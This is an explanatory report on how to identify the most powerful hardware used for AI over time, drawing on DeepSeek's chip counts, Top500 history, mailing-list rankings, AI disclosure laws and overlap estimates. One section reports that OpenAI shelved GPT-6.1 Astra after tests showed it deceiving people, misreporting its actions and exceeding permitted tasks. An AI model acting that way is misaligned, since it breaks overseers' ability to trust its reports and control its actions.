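People can also confuse the chips used in a final training run with a company's whole fleet, as the dispute over the Chinese company DeepSeek shows. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek wrote that it had trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 2,048 H800s. NVIDIA designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with US export rules. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 57 days on those chips. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour.

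The numbers for DeepSeek's V3 are consistent, though many readers found the cost too low to believe. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in 2.788 million GPU-hours, the chips had to average a third of their 16-bit peak, which is ordinary. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high.

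In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper chips: 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood the number to be 50,000 H100s. An H20 has only about 0.15 times the computing power of an H100, so the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate are equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, about half of Wang's figure.

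DeepSeek's figure and SemiAnalysis' can both be true. DeepSeek reported the chips it used for one training run over two months, while SemiAnalysis estimated all the chips that two related companies could use for any purpose, including research, financial trading and serving customers. DeepSeek's report says the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments.

There is good evidence that the fleet was larger than 2,048 chips. In a 2024 paper, High-Flyer and DeepSeek staff described a cluster of about 10,000 A100s. In early 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that it had used up to 278 servers with eight H800s each, or 2,224 chips, just to run V3 and its successor R1 for users. The evidence for 50,000 chips is much weaker, because SemiAnalysis published no purchase records or other documents that outsiders could check.

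Other companies' spending shares don't settle the matter either. If V3's run was between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research compute, the total was $25 million to $58 million. At $2 per chip-hour, this would pay for about 1,400 to 3,300 chips for a year. DeepSeek released other models in the same period, which raises the figure, but research on this scale would need far fewer than 50,000 chips. If the 50,000 figure is right, most of the chips were probably used for other work or had arrived only recently.

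For a record of hardware, DeepSeek's older cluster of 10,000 A100s is a better entry than the 2,048 H800s used to train V3. The A100s had a combined 16-bit peak of 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, compared with 2.0 × 10¹⁸ for the H800s.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and other unreleased models

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model deceived people more than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) calls the decision a cancellation. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

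A survey of released models would therefore skip from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 and miss GPT-6.1. OpenAI had finished or nearly finished training that model and considered it good enough to schedule for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. GPT-6.1 failed for reasons unrelated to the size of its training run, so there is no reason to assume that unreleased models are small.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how much compute the survey would miss. GPT-6.1 might have been a large new run or a modest amount of extra training on GPT-6. If GPT-6.2 is a repaired version of GPT-6.1, its total would include most of the missing compute, because Epoch AI counts the training of the earlier model. The work on GPT-6.1 would never appear in any published total if OpenAI started again from GPT-6.

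The public knows about GPT-6.1 only because OpenAI announced its decision. Companies probably abandon more models without mentioning them. Other models are secret only temporarily. By Epoch AI's dates, GPT-4.5 finished training about five months before its release. During those months, what may have been the largest training run in the world was missing from every list of models.

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn of 2026, and Bloomberg reported in November that training had only recently resumed. The chips stayed in place, so a list of installations would not have changed. Unreleased models are therefore a smaller problem for a record of installed hardware than for a record of training runs.

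### State and classified work

Governments sometimes disclose that a machine exists but keep its work secret. El Capitan, which the US government uses mainly for nuclear weapons research, appears near the top of the Top500 with its measured speed. It can train neural networks, but the share of its time spent on AI is partly classified and could be large or almost zero.

Other machines may be entirely secret. These are harder to find than company sites through satellite images, permits and chip sales, because a state can withhold permits, classify contracts and buy through intermediaries. Sales totals don't rule out a secret machine with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about 0.5% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

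The largest companies now spend so much that a secret project of similar size would be hard to fund without anyone noticing. At $2 per H100-hour, a year's use of 1 million H100-equivalents costs about $17.5 billion. A government is therefore unlikely to hold the current record in secret, but this argument is much weaker for earlier decades, when a record-setting machine cost only a few million dollars.

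### What governments can learn

Officials can demand figures that companies keep from the public. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list required reports from AI developers and cloud companies, and an international registry of chips, among the ways governments can keep track of AI. They describe compute as easy to measure, report and verify, but this is true only for a company that owns the machine and has its logs, or for outsiders who have a legal right to see them.

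| Law or order | Covers training runs or clusters? | Threshold | Does the public see compute figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training runs | 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Both | 10²⁶ FLOP for a model, 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster | No |
| California, SB 53 | Training runs | 10²⁶ FLOP | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Training runs | 10²⁶ FLOP | No |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Besides the final run, this total includes work meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also document the training compute and training time, and provide this documentation to the regulator on request. The Commission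 must publish a list of these models but does not have to disclose their compute. A model's being listed would suggest that it passed the threshold, though the Commission can also add smaller models for other reasons. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

The US order came closest to collecting the information that a record of hardware needs. Signed by President Biden in October 2023, it required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and from anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster. Cluster owners had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had fast enough connections between them and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

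The order did not specify a numerical precision for that limit. The first version of xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, had a 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, just below the threshold, and an 8-bit peak about twice the threshold. The order's phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the higher figure, so xAI would probably have had to report the cluster. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent rule for regular reports. Any reports that companies had already submitted remained confidential.

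California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model they deploy, and tell the state about serious incidents. They don't have to publish the number of operations or describe the hardware, so a report under this law shows only that training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely after amendments in 2026 and doesn't require those details either. Neither state requires owners to register a cluster.

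So far, companies have disclosed more about research compute in filings to sell shares than under AI laws. Denain and Wu call these filings their best source, and they expect more from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic. SpaceX's filing gave chip counts for Colossus 2. Anthropic's gave its spending on compute, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that the company redacted the total it has committed to spend. MarketWatch estimated commitments of up to $807 billion, while Reuters, using an earlier confidential version of the filing, reported at least $518 billion over a decade. The two totals count different kinds of commitment, and neither shows how many chips Anthropic will be able to use on one task.

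## Asking experts: mailing lists compared with systematic surveys

The people who sell, service and use large computers often know about machines that don't appear in filings or press releases. Someone looking for the most powerful machine of a given year can ask them informally, for example on a mailing list, or run a survey with fixed questions and check the answers. Between 1993 and 1995 these two approaches produced rival rankings of the world's supercomputers. Neither ranking was about AI, but they covered many of the same machines at about the same time, so their errors can be compared.

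### Ahrendt's list of computing sites

Gunter Ahrendt, who posted from the University of Western Australia, compiled a "List of the world's most powerful computing sites" that appeared about once a week in comp.sys.super, an internet discussion group about supercomputers. May (1994) copied the top 13 sites from the July 3, 1994 edition into *NSA and CSS Computer Resources*, a message to the cypherpunks mailing list, which covered cryptography and privacy.

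Ahrendt ranked sites by adding up the ratings of their machines. A machine's rating was its speed on BT, a NASA test program, divided by the speed of a one-processor Cray Y-MP. Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory came first with a total of 381, nearly all of it from one machine, the Numerical Wind Tunnel.

Many of these ratings were extrapolations. Ahrendt had a BT rating of 5.1 for two of the Wind Tunnel's processors. The machine had 140 processors, so he multiplied by 70 and got 357. This assumes that 140 processors work together as efficiently as two, which is rarely true, because a larger machine usually loses more time to communication. Ahrendt put a tilde before approximate ratings and a question mark after guesses based on peak speed, but some of the scaled-up ratings have neither mark.

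The ratings also changed when the hardware apparently hadn't. May had earlier posted a mid-1993 excerpt in which a 512-processor Connection Machine CM-5 at the National Security Agency (NSA) was rated at about 35. A year later, the same model at the same site was rated at 44.8. The rating for a 16-processor Cray C916 rose by a similar proportion, from 27.9 to 35.5. New test results or better software could explain this, but joining the two editions into a series would show growth of more than a quarter that didn't come from new machines.

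May thought that even an intelligence agency would find it hard to keep a supercomputer secret, because the manufacturer knew what it had sold and serviced, and "word gets out". He also thought an agency had little reason to try. He considered Ahrendt's list accurate but didn't explain how he had checked it.

### How the Top500 began

The Top500 grew out of statistics that Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim had published every year since 1986. He counted vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) explains that these counts had become almost meaningless by the end of the decade, because some manufacturers were selling much smaller vector machines and others were selling computers with hundreds or thousands of ordinary processors. Meuer and Erich Strohmaier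 experimented with other measures for two years, then decided to rank a fixed number of systems by measured speed.

They chose LINPACK because it had by far the most published results. The NAS benchmarks, which include BT, mostly resembled real applications more closely, but none of them had enough results to rank more than 40% of the systems. Ahrendt's choice of test was defensible, but it forced him to estimate much more.

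Meuer and Strohmaier wanted measurements so that they could exclude what they later called "outlandish" estimates for systems that didn't work reliably or didn't exist. But according to Top500's description of its method, they used a result from a smaller LINPACK problem when the main one was missing, and in a few cases they interpolated between two measured sizes or adjusted for processor speed. If they had no data for a model, they used the result of the next smaller system that someone had measured. This last rule tends to understate a machine's speed, whereas Ahrendt's scaling tends to overstate it.

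The organizers also checked whether listed machines existed. They compared sources, drew a random sample of systems, and asked whoever had supplied the information to put them in touch with the site. When many machines made by SGI suddenly appeared in the November 1994 list, Meuer asked Horst Simon, who knew many people at American computing centers, to investigate. In *A Chat with TOP500 Co-Author Horst Simon*, an interview with Sieslack, Simon recalled that SGI's claims were correct. From then on he made random checks through his network of colleagues. The systematic survey therefore also depended on experts' personal knowledge, but used it to test particular claims.

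The two lists weren't fully independent at first. In *Jack Dongarra on TOP500*, Dongarra, who created LINPACK and became one of the Top500's authors, told Sieslack that a test version of May 1993 drew partly on Ahrendt's list and on a report about supercomputers in Japan. He said that the first two Top500 lists used information from both, but also that the organizers had relied only on submissions from sites and vendors since June 1993, when the first official list came out. These statements are consistent only if he counted the test version as the first list. Otherwise, the November 1993 list still used Ahrendt's information.

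This matters because the organizers used that November list to compare the two rankings, and any entries the Top500 had copied from Ahrendt were bound to match. Top500's *The TOP25 Supercomputer* (1994) found considerable overlap and called the results "fairly consistent". It also noted that Ahrendt updated his list more often and sometimes relied on estimates, because BT results for new machines could be slow to appear. Top500 (1996) repeated the assessment almost word for word for the November 1995 list, so it is doubtful that anyone made a new comparison.

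### The same machines in mid-1994

Ahrendt posted the list on July 3, 1994, soon enough after the June list from Top500 (1994) that individual machines can be matched between the two. Seven of the Top500's ten fastest systems also appear in the part of Ahrendt's list that May copied.

| Top500 rank | Site and machine | LINPACK speed, billion FLOP/s | Ahrendt's rating | Rating per billion FLOP/s |
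|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandia, Intel Paragon | 143.4 | 98 | 0.7 |
| 2 | National Aerospace Laboratory, Numerical Wind Tunnel | 124.0 | 357 | 2.9 |
| 3 | Los Alamos, CM-5 | 59.7 | 92.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Minnesota Supercomputer Center, CM-5 | 50.5 | 78.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | Angstrom Technology Partnership, Fujitsu VPP500 | 32.9 | 76.8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | University of Tsukuba, Fujitsu VPP500 | 32.9 | 72 | 2.2 |
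| 9 | NSA, CM-5 | 30.4 | 44.8 | 1.5 |

The other three machines were at the Japanese institute RIKEN, the American supercomputing center NCSA, and the manufacturer Hitachi. Their absence from Ahrendt's top 13 isn't evidence of an error. A site needed a total of about 75 to make the list, and at his usual rates the RIKEN machine would have scored 67 and NCSA's CM-5 would have scored 44.8.

Both lists rank the seven machines in the same order, except that the top two are swapped. The top position matters most for a record of the most powerful machine. Top500 put Sandia's Paragon 16% ahead of the Wind Tunnel, while Ahrendt put the Wind Tunnel ahead by a factor of 3.6.

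Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. The Top500's organizers noted that highly parallel machines generally compared less well with vector machines on BT than on LINPACK. The Paragon had 3,680 ordinary processors, while the Wind Tunnel had 140 powerful vector processors. Ahrendt's extrapolation from two processors presumably widened the gap.

Top500's measurement also showed only the best speed achieved so far. By November 1995, the Wind Tunnel had reached 170 billion FLOP/s with the same 140 processors and the same peak speed (Top500 1995), probably because its operators had improved their LINPACK program. According to Strohmaier and colleagues' history, the Wind Tunnel ranked first in November 1993 and again in November 1994, so Sandia's lead in between may have depended on how well each team had tuned its program by June.

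The lists also disagree about the size of some machines. Top500 gave Minnesota's CM-5 864 processors and Ahrendt gave it 896. For the Angstrom Technology Partnership's VPP500, the figures were 30 and 32. The differences are only 4% and 7%, and nothing in the lists shows which figures were right.

A machine missing from the Top500's top ten is a more serious discrepancy. In an entry dated June 17, Ahrendt listed a Cray T3D with 512 processors at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. A T3D with 1,024 processors later reached 100.5 billion FLOP/s on LINPACK, so the Pittsburgh machine should have reached about 50 billion, enough for fifth place. Ahrendt may have had more recent information than the Top500, or he may have listed the machine before all of it was working.

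### Machines and sites

Ahrendt's headline ranking was of sites, while the Top500's was of machines. The NSA's headquarters came second on Ahrendt's list with a total of 196 for ten machines, and the largest of these, the CM-5, accounted for less than a quarter of that. If the machines couldn't work together on one task, the CM-5's speed is the better measure of the largest installation there.

The Top500's organizers also ranked sites. Their *List of the TOP25 Sites* added up the LINPACK speeds of all the listed machines that belonged to the same organizational unit at the same location. The November 1995 version ranked manufacturers separately, because the organizers wanted to show where the computing power for science and research was concentrated. The main Top500 list also limits how much of a manufacturer's own equipment can count. Ahrendt ranked manufacturers together with other sites,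 and Cray Research's own computer center came fifth on his list.

Whether a list should include manufacturers' own machines depends on its purpose. A company's test machines may do no research, but excluding them would leave out the Cray and Control Data machines that ran chess programs before delivery.

Ahrendt's list gives some support to Moravec's recollection that most supercomputers were at nuclear weapons laboratories or the NSA. Those organizations ran five of the top 13 sites in July 1994 and had 40% of the combined rating. Their share is 51% without Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory, whose total depends on the extrapolation from two processors. The list doesn't show what any of the sites used their machines for. The Top500's reports on the leading 25 sites were partly meant to describe this, so they were potentially more useful than either ranking for finding AI work.

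### Counting the NSA's computers

Ahrendt and the Top500 differed most in how many computers they found at intelligence agencies. Ahrendt's excerpts show nine NSA machines in mid-1993 and 14 a year later, with ten of the 14 at the agency's Maryland headquarters and four in Dallas, Texas. Top500's *National Security Agency* page shows two systems in each 1993 list and six in the June 1994 list.

Even the smallest machines on Ahrendt's 1993 list, Cray Y-MPs with eight processors, were fast enough for the first Top500 list, so size doesn't explain the difference. The Top500 rates such a machine at about 2.1 billion FLOP/s, five times the speed needed to enter that first list. Strohmaier gave other reasons in *Erich Strohmaier and the TOP500* (Bashor, 2012). Some centers with classified work had told the organizers not to publish their systems, and in the early years others feared that a high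 ranking would endanger funding for their next machine.

Ahrendt's larger count isn't necessarily more accurate. In 1993 he placed three of the NSA's Crays in California, but the excerpt from 1994 shows no California site and four Crays of the same model in Dallas. The lists don't show whether the agency moved them, Ahrendt corrected a mistake, or the California site fell out of the top 13.

Another participant in the cypherpunks discussion, Wilson (1994), claimed in *'Black' budget purchases* that commercial databases contained the records of the Maryland Procurement Office, which bought equipment for the NSA. He said the records covered all of the intelligence agencies' secret purchases, and that some databases had since removed them. Purchase records would be stronger evidence than word of mouth, but Wilson didn't publish any, so his message can't confirm or correct Ahrendt's entries.

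The Top500 sometimes included a secret machine without naming its owner. In November 1995 the fourth-fastest system was a Cray T3D at a site in the United States listed only as "Government". Top500's separate ranking of sites for that date put the NSA third, with 156.5 billion FLOP/s. The four machines listed openly under the agency's name had at most 122 billion in total, since the fastest of them reached 30.4 billion. Adding the T3D's 100.5 billion would more than cover the difference, so the organizers probably counted the unnamed machine as the NSA's in one publication and withheld the name in another.

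Classified systems were still on the list in 2000, when Route Fifty's *U.S. government has world's six fastest computers* counted 75 systems owned by the US government, 17 of them listed as classified. As with El Capitan, the list doesn't show whether anyone used these machines for AI.

### A machine that may never have existed

The most powerful computer on Ahrendt's July 1994 list had not been built. He listed it under the NSA's headquarters as "NSA SMPP-2/2M", due in the last quarter of 1996, and rated it at about 7,407, which is 21 times his rating for the Wind Tunnel. He marked the entry as a guess and left it out of the site's total, so it didn't affect the ranking.

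May (1994), in *A 4000-Cray Machine at NSA in 1997?*, wondered whether "2M" meant two million processors and who the contractor was. He called his idea very speculative. Six weeks later, Farber (1994), in *Cray Computer & NSA To Develop Scalable Supercomputer*, circulated a news report about a joint development agreement worth up to $9.2 million. Cray Computer and the NSA planned to combine a two-processor Cray-3 with an array of 512,000 very simple processors.

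It could be an early stage of the same project. Ahrendt's list also showed a two-processor Cray-3 leaving the NSA in the quarter the SMPP was due to arrive. But the announced array had only a quarter of May's two million processors, and no document links the two names. No machine on the Top500's page for the NSA resembles either description.

Even if the NSA had received such a machine, the rating would be hard to believe. The announced array had 128 million bytes of memory, or 250 bytes per processor. That might be enough for simple operations on codes, but it is very little for the scientific calculations in BT. As with the CM-2, its speed would have depended so much on the program that a single rating would mean little.

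This entry shows the risk of including rumors and plans in a list. Ahrendt's readers heard about a possible new machine before the news report appeared, but anyone who missed the plus sign in front of its delivery date would have listed a nonexistent machine as the 1994 record holder. The Top500's requirement for a LINPACK result was designed to prevent that error.

### Mailing-list discussions of AI hardware

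People on mailing lists about AI and the future also discussed large computers, but far less carefully than Ahrendt. In February 1999, a member of Extropians, a list about radical future technology, asked whether the hardware of the time could support a self-improving AI. Brown (1999), in *Is an SI possible with todays hardware?*, replied that the fastest neural-network system he knew of was the CAM-Brain Machine from the company Genobyte.

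Brown wrote that the machine used 72 FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rearrange, to simulate 1,152 simplified neurons at a time. By switching quickly between groups of neurons, it could simulate about 37 million of them at roughly the speed of a human brain. Alternatively, it could update each of 1,152 neurons 10 million times a second, for a total of about 11.5 billion updates per second.

This can't be converted to connections per second, the unit researchers used for the machines of the 1980s, because Brown didn't say how many connections each neuron had. He also didn't describe any program run on the machine, and he cited only Genobyte's own web page. His answer gives later researchers a useful lead, since it names a machine and its maker. But Brown claimed only that he knew of nothing faster, which is weak evidence that nothing faster existed.

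Most of his message is about systems that someone could build, which don't belong in a historical record. He estimated that 100 cabinets with two machines each would hold around 10⁹ well-connected neurons. By his figure of 37 million per machine, 200 machines would simulate 7.4 billion, so he was rounding heavily. He then multiplied by further factors of ten for better networking and reached 10¹² simplified neurons for several billion dollars.

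Ten years later, members of SL4, a list about superhuman AI, discussed Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge with a peak speed of 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In *The Jaguar Supercomputer*, Mahoney (2009) calculated whether Jaguar could simulate a network the size of a human brain, assuming 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections. Listing the connections would take 4,000 terabytes, but Jaguar had 299 terabytes of memory. Reading the connections in random order, at 50 nanoseconds each, would make the simulation about a billion times slower than a brain.

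Mahoney then proposed a more efficient arrangement in which each of a million processors would simulate one cubic millimeter of brain tissue, since neurons connect mostly to their neighbors. He estimated 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per second for each processor and concluded that a few hundred Jaguars would be enough. His upper figure gives 10¹⁸ operations per second in total, about 430 times Jaguar's peak.

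The arithmetic is reasonable, but it only covers Jaguar's capacity. Mahoney didn't mention any neural network that someone had trained or run on Jaguar, and he pointed out that software and training data were separate problems. The thread therefore isn't evidence that Jaguar was used as AI hardware in 2009.

Another SL4 member asked about good hardware with circuits that behave as neural networks. Mahoney recalled a desk-sized, four-neuron machine described in W. Ross Ashby's *Design for a Brain* and experimental chips from the 1980s, including one that simulated a retina. He thought little had come of the chips because experiments were easier in software. He didn't mention the CAM-Brain Machine, although it was closer to what the question described. Experts answering from memory tend to name what they have read about. Hanson's recollection of Connection Machines also needed support from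 other evidence.

Ahrendt's list was better evidence because he recorded sites, model names, sizes and dates, and readers could challenge each entry. The AI threads lasted a few messages, and the questions were mostly about what was possible. It would be more useful to ask each person for the largest machine they knew had run an AI program, along with the program, the date, the number of processors used and a document that confirms it.

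### Why surveys of researchers miss the largest machines

Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of these problems because everyone answers the same questions. But they are usually meant to describe ordinary access to hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, for example, covered only academics, not researchers at the largest companies, and because recruitment was informal, it has no meaningful response rate.

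Even a perfectly random sample would often miss the largest machine. If k of the N researchers in a field have used it, and a survey reaches s of them at random, the chance of reaching at least one user is approximately

chance = 1 − (1 − k/N)ˢ

Suppose the field has 50,000 researchers and 100 of them have used the machine. A sample of 50 would have a 10% chance of including at least one of those users, and a sample of 229, the number who answered the 2023 survey of language researchers, would have a 37% chance. A 95% chance would require about 1,500 answers. If only one in five users were willing to talk about the machine, the sample of 229 would have a 9% chance of including a willing user, and a 95% chance would require about 7,500 answers.

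A survey that asks people how many GPUs they have access to can miss a large cluster even if one of its users answers. Someone allowed to use eight GPUs in a cluster of 10,000 will correctly report eight.

The highest answer in the survey of language researchers was 3,000 GPUs, about an eighth of the number that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. A sample's mean and spread are informative about typical access, but its highest value depends on whether one particular person answered.

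Increasing the sample is inefficient. The Top500 organizers had much more success contacting people likely to know about large machines. Before each list, they ask both computing sites and manufacturers for data and resolve any differences. A manufacturer can report on hundreds of customers, so a few well-placed people may cover more of the largest systems than thousands of randomly chosen researchers.

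Asking owners and sellers introduces its own bias. Strohmaier recalled that at first only manufacturers who expected to do well submitted data. Later, some asked how large a system they would have to build to get on the list. Companies may also hide a machine to keep its size from competitors. A survey for AI hardware would need to ask several groups, including users, manufacturers and data-center staff, and record who refused.

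### Estimating what two lists miss

When two surveys cover the same kind of machine, their overlap can indicate how many machines both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch of animals and later checking what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one list has n₁ machines, another has n₂, and m machines appear on both. If the second list is like a random sample of all machines, the share of it that also appears on the first, m/n₂, should be about the same as the first list's share of the total, n₁/N. Solving for N gives

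total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, a mailing list finds 40 machines, a systematic survey finds 60, and 30 appear on both lists. If the two methods' omissions are independent, the estimated total is 40 × 60 / 30 = 80. By this estimate, the mailing list found half of the machines and the survey found three-quarters. Together the lists contain 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 different machines, so about ten are missing from both.

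The method undercounts machines if some are too secret for either the mailing list or the survey to find. If there are 20 such machines, the true total is 100, but the three counts don't change, so the estimate is still 80 and no statistical adjustment to those counts can reveal the error.

This can happen even if every machine has some chance of being found. Suppose there are 50 famous machines and 50 obscure ones, and each list independently includes 80% of the famous machines and 10% of the obscure ones.

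| | True number | On each list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous machines | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Obscure machines | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 32.5 |

The estimate is 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62, when the true total is 100. It is too low because both lists include many of the same easy-to-find machines, which makes the overlap large. Estimating famous and obscure machines separately would solve the problem in this example, but it is difficult with real data. The overlap among obscure machines is only half a machine, so one chance match more or less would greatly change the result.

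Copying between lists also lowers the estimate. In the example with lists of 40 and 60 machines, suppose the survey copied ten of its 60 entries from the mailing list and would not have found them otherwise. Without those ten, the lists have 40 and 50 machines and share 20, so the estimate rises from 80 to 100. At least the test version of the Top500 drew on Ahrendt's list, so an overlap estimate for 1993 would probably be too low.

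Errors in matching, by contrast, raise the estimate. The Sandia machine is "XP/S140" in the Top500 and "Paragon-1840" in Ahrendt's list, so comparing names alone would count it as two machines. Missing five of the 30 matches in the original example would raise the estimate from 80 to 96. Listing planned machines as if they were running would also raise it, because such entries seldom have a match.

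The NSA's machines in mid-1994 show how unstable the method is with small numbers. Ahrendt listed 14 of them and the Top500 listed six. The Top500's page for the agency includes two Intel Paragons dated 1994 that aren't on Ahrendt's list. By his rates they would have scored 7.7 and 6.0, above his minimum of 4. If both were among the six and the other four were on Ahrendt's list, the estimate is 14 × 6 / 4 = 21 machines. If only three of the six were on his list, it is 28. But the Paragons may have arrived after July, in which case all six might be on his list and the estimate would fall to 14.

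Pilz and colleagues used part of the same reasoning when they checked their list of machines against a list of the 25 largest training runs and treated the share of runs with a known machine as a measure of coverage. But both lists depend on what companies disclose, so a company that publishes neither its models nor its clusters would be missing from both.

An overlap estimate also gives only the number of missing machines, not their speed. In the first example, the ten missing machines could all be small, or one could be faster than any of the 70 on the lists. Adding another mailing list with the same kind of members would help little. A source that tends to miss different machines, such as purchase records, electricity permits or a manufacturer's service staff, is more likely to include one that both lists missed.

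## Building one record over time

No single source covers the whole period from the 1950s to 2026. A record of the largest hardware used for AI has to combine recollections and benchmark papers for the early decades, papers and leaks for the 2010s, and announcements, satellite images and company filings for recent years. These sources miss different machines and measure size in different ways, so the combined record is only roughly consistent.

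### The candidates

The table below lists the strongest candidates for each date. For dates before 2019, it includes a machine only if there is some evidence that someone ran an AI program on it. From 2019, it also includes the largest known machines that companies built for AI. Scientific supercomputers with AI chips are included from 2019 too, because Pilz and colleagues count them. Speeds from 2019 onward are 16-bit peaks. The last column rates how likely it is that the machine held the record, not whether it existed.

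| Date | System and owner | Chips or speed | AI use | Main evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704, several laboratories | Under 1 MIPS | Early AI programs | Moravec's recollection | Low |
| 1960–1987 | No secure candidate | – | Chess on new Control Data and Cray machines | Recollections | Gap |
| 1988 | Warp, Carnegie Mellon | 10⁸ FLOP/s peak | Trained a network to find roads | Research paper | Low |
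| 1989 | GF11, IBM | 3.8 × 10⁹ FLOP/s achieved | Neural-network benchmark | Research paper | Medium |
| 1990–1999 | No secure candidate | – | Chess on Deep Blue, neural networks on a CM-2 | Papers | Gap |
| 2000 | Bunyip, a research cluster | 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s achieved | Trained neural networks | Research paper | Low |
| 2001–2011 | No secure candidate | – | Brain simulation on IBM's BlueGene/L | Papers | Gap |
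| 2012 | Google's cluster | 16,000 processor cores | Learned to recognize images | Google's own account | Medium |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero's hardware, Google DeepMind | About 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s achieved | Learned Go | Estimated training total | Low |
| January 2019 | Summit, Oak Ridge | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Mainly science | Official specifications | Medium |
| 2020 | Microsoft's cluster for OpenAI | 10,000 GPUs, about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | GPT-3 | Announcement and paper | Medium, for machines built for AI |
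| 2021 | Sunway OceanLight, China | 5.95 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Mainly science | Limited public details | Low |
| 2022 | Frontier, Oak Ridge | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Mainly science | Official specifications | Medium |
| 2022 | Microsoft's cluster for OpenAI | About 25,000 A100s, 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | GPT-4 | Leak | Medium, for machines built for AI |
| Mid-2024 | Google's Papillion site or Microsoft's Goodyear site | 80,000 H100-equivalents; 40,000–100,000 H100s | GPT-4.5 at Goodyear | Images and outside estimates | Low |
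| February 2025 | Colossus, xAI | 200,000 chips, 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Grok models | Announcements, images, utility records | High |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 300,000 H100-equivalents | Anthropic's models | Images and permits | Medium |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Three companies' AI work | SpaceX's filing and images | High |

The gaps add up to 49 years. Large computers existed throughout, but little evidence connects the largest of them to AI. New evidence could easily displace even the entries between the gaps. By 1995 Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel had reached 170 billion FLOP/s on LINPACK, slightly more than Bunyip achieved five years later. If someone trained a large neural network on a machine of that class in the late 1990s, that training run would probably replace Bunyip's entry.

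Google's entry for 2012 is a network that learned to detect cats and faces from unlabeled video images. It trained on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. If each core had a peak of 10 to 20 billion FLOP/s, a reasonable guess for the time, the cluster could do 1.6 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is 50 to 100 times the peak of the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet the same year. So AlexNet, which usually marks the start of the modern period in histories of training compute, didn't run on the largest AI hardware of 2012.

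The AlphaGo Zero figure is weaker because it comes from the training total of roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days and a guess at the length of the run. A 40-day run would need an average of about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and a 20-day run would need twice that. Epoch AI notes that most of the computation went into simulated games to produce training data. Many chips can play separate games without exchanging much information, so the total may describe a loose collection of hardware rather than one installation. The machine Google used in those years to search for good network designs is better documented. OpenAI lists 800 K40 graphics processors running for 28 days, with a combined peak of about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

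From 2019 to 2023, which machine counts as the largest used for AI depends on whether scientific supercomputers are included. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) describes GPT-3's system as effectively one of the five largest supercomputers, but its 16-bit peak speed was only 36% of Summit's. The choice also changes the growth rate, because peak speed grew about 2.9 times a year from Microsoft's 2020 cluster to Colossus, compared with 1.9 times a year from Summit to Colossus.

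The choice of measure can also change which machine ranks first. In January 2019 Summit was the fastest, with 27,648 chips and a power requirement of 13 MW. Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine from 2013, wasn't among the ten fastest, but it would have ranked first by chip count or electrical power, with 48,000 chips and a requirement of 24 MW.

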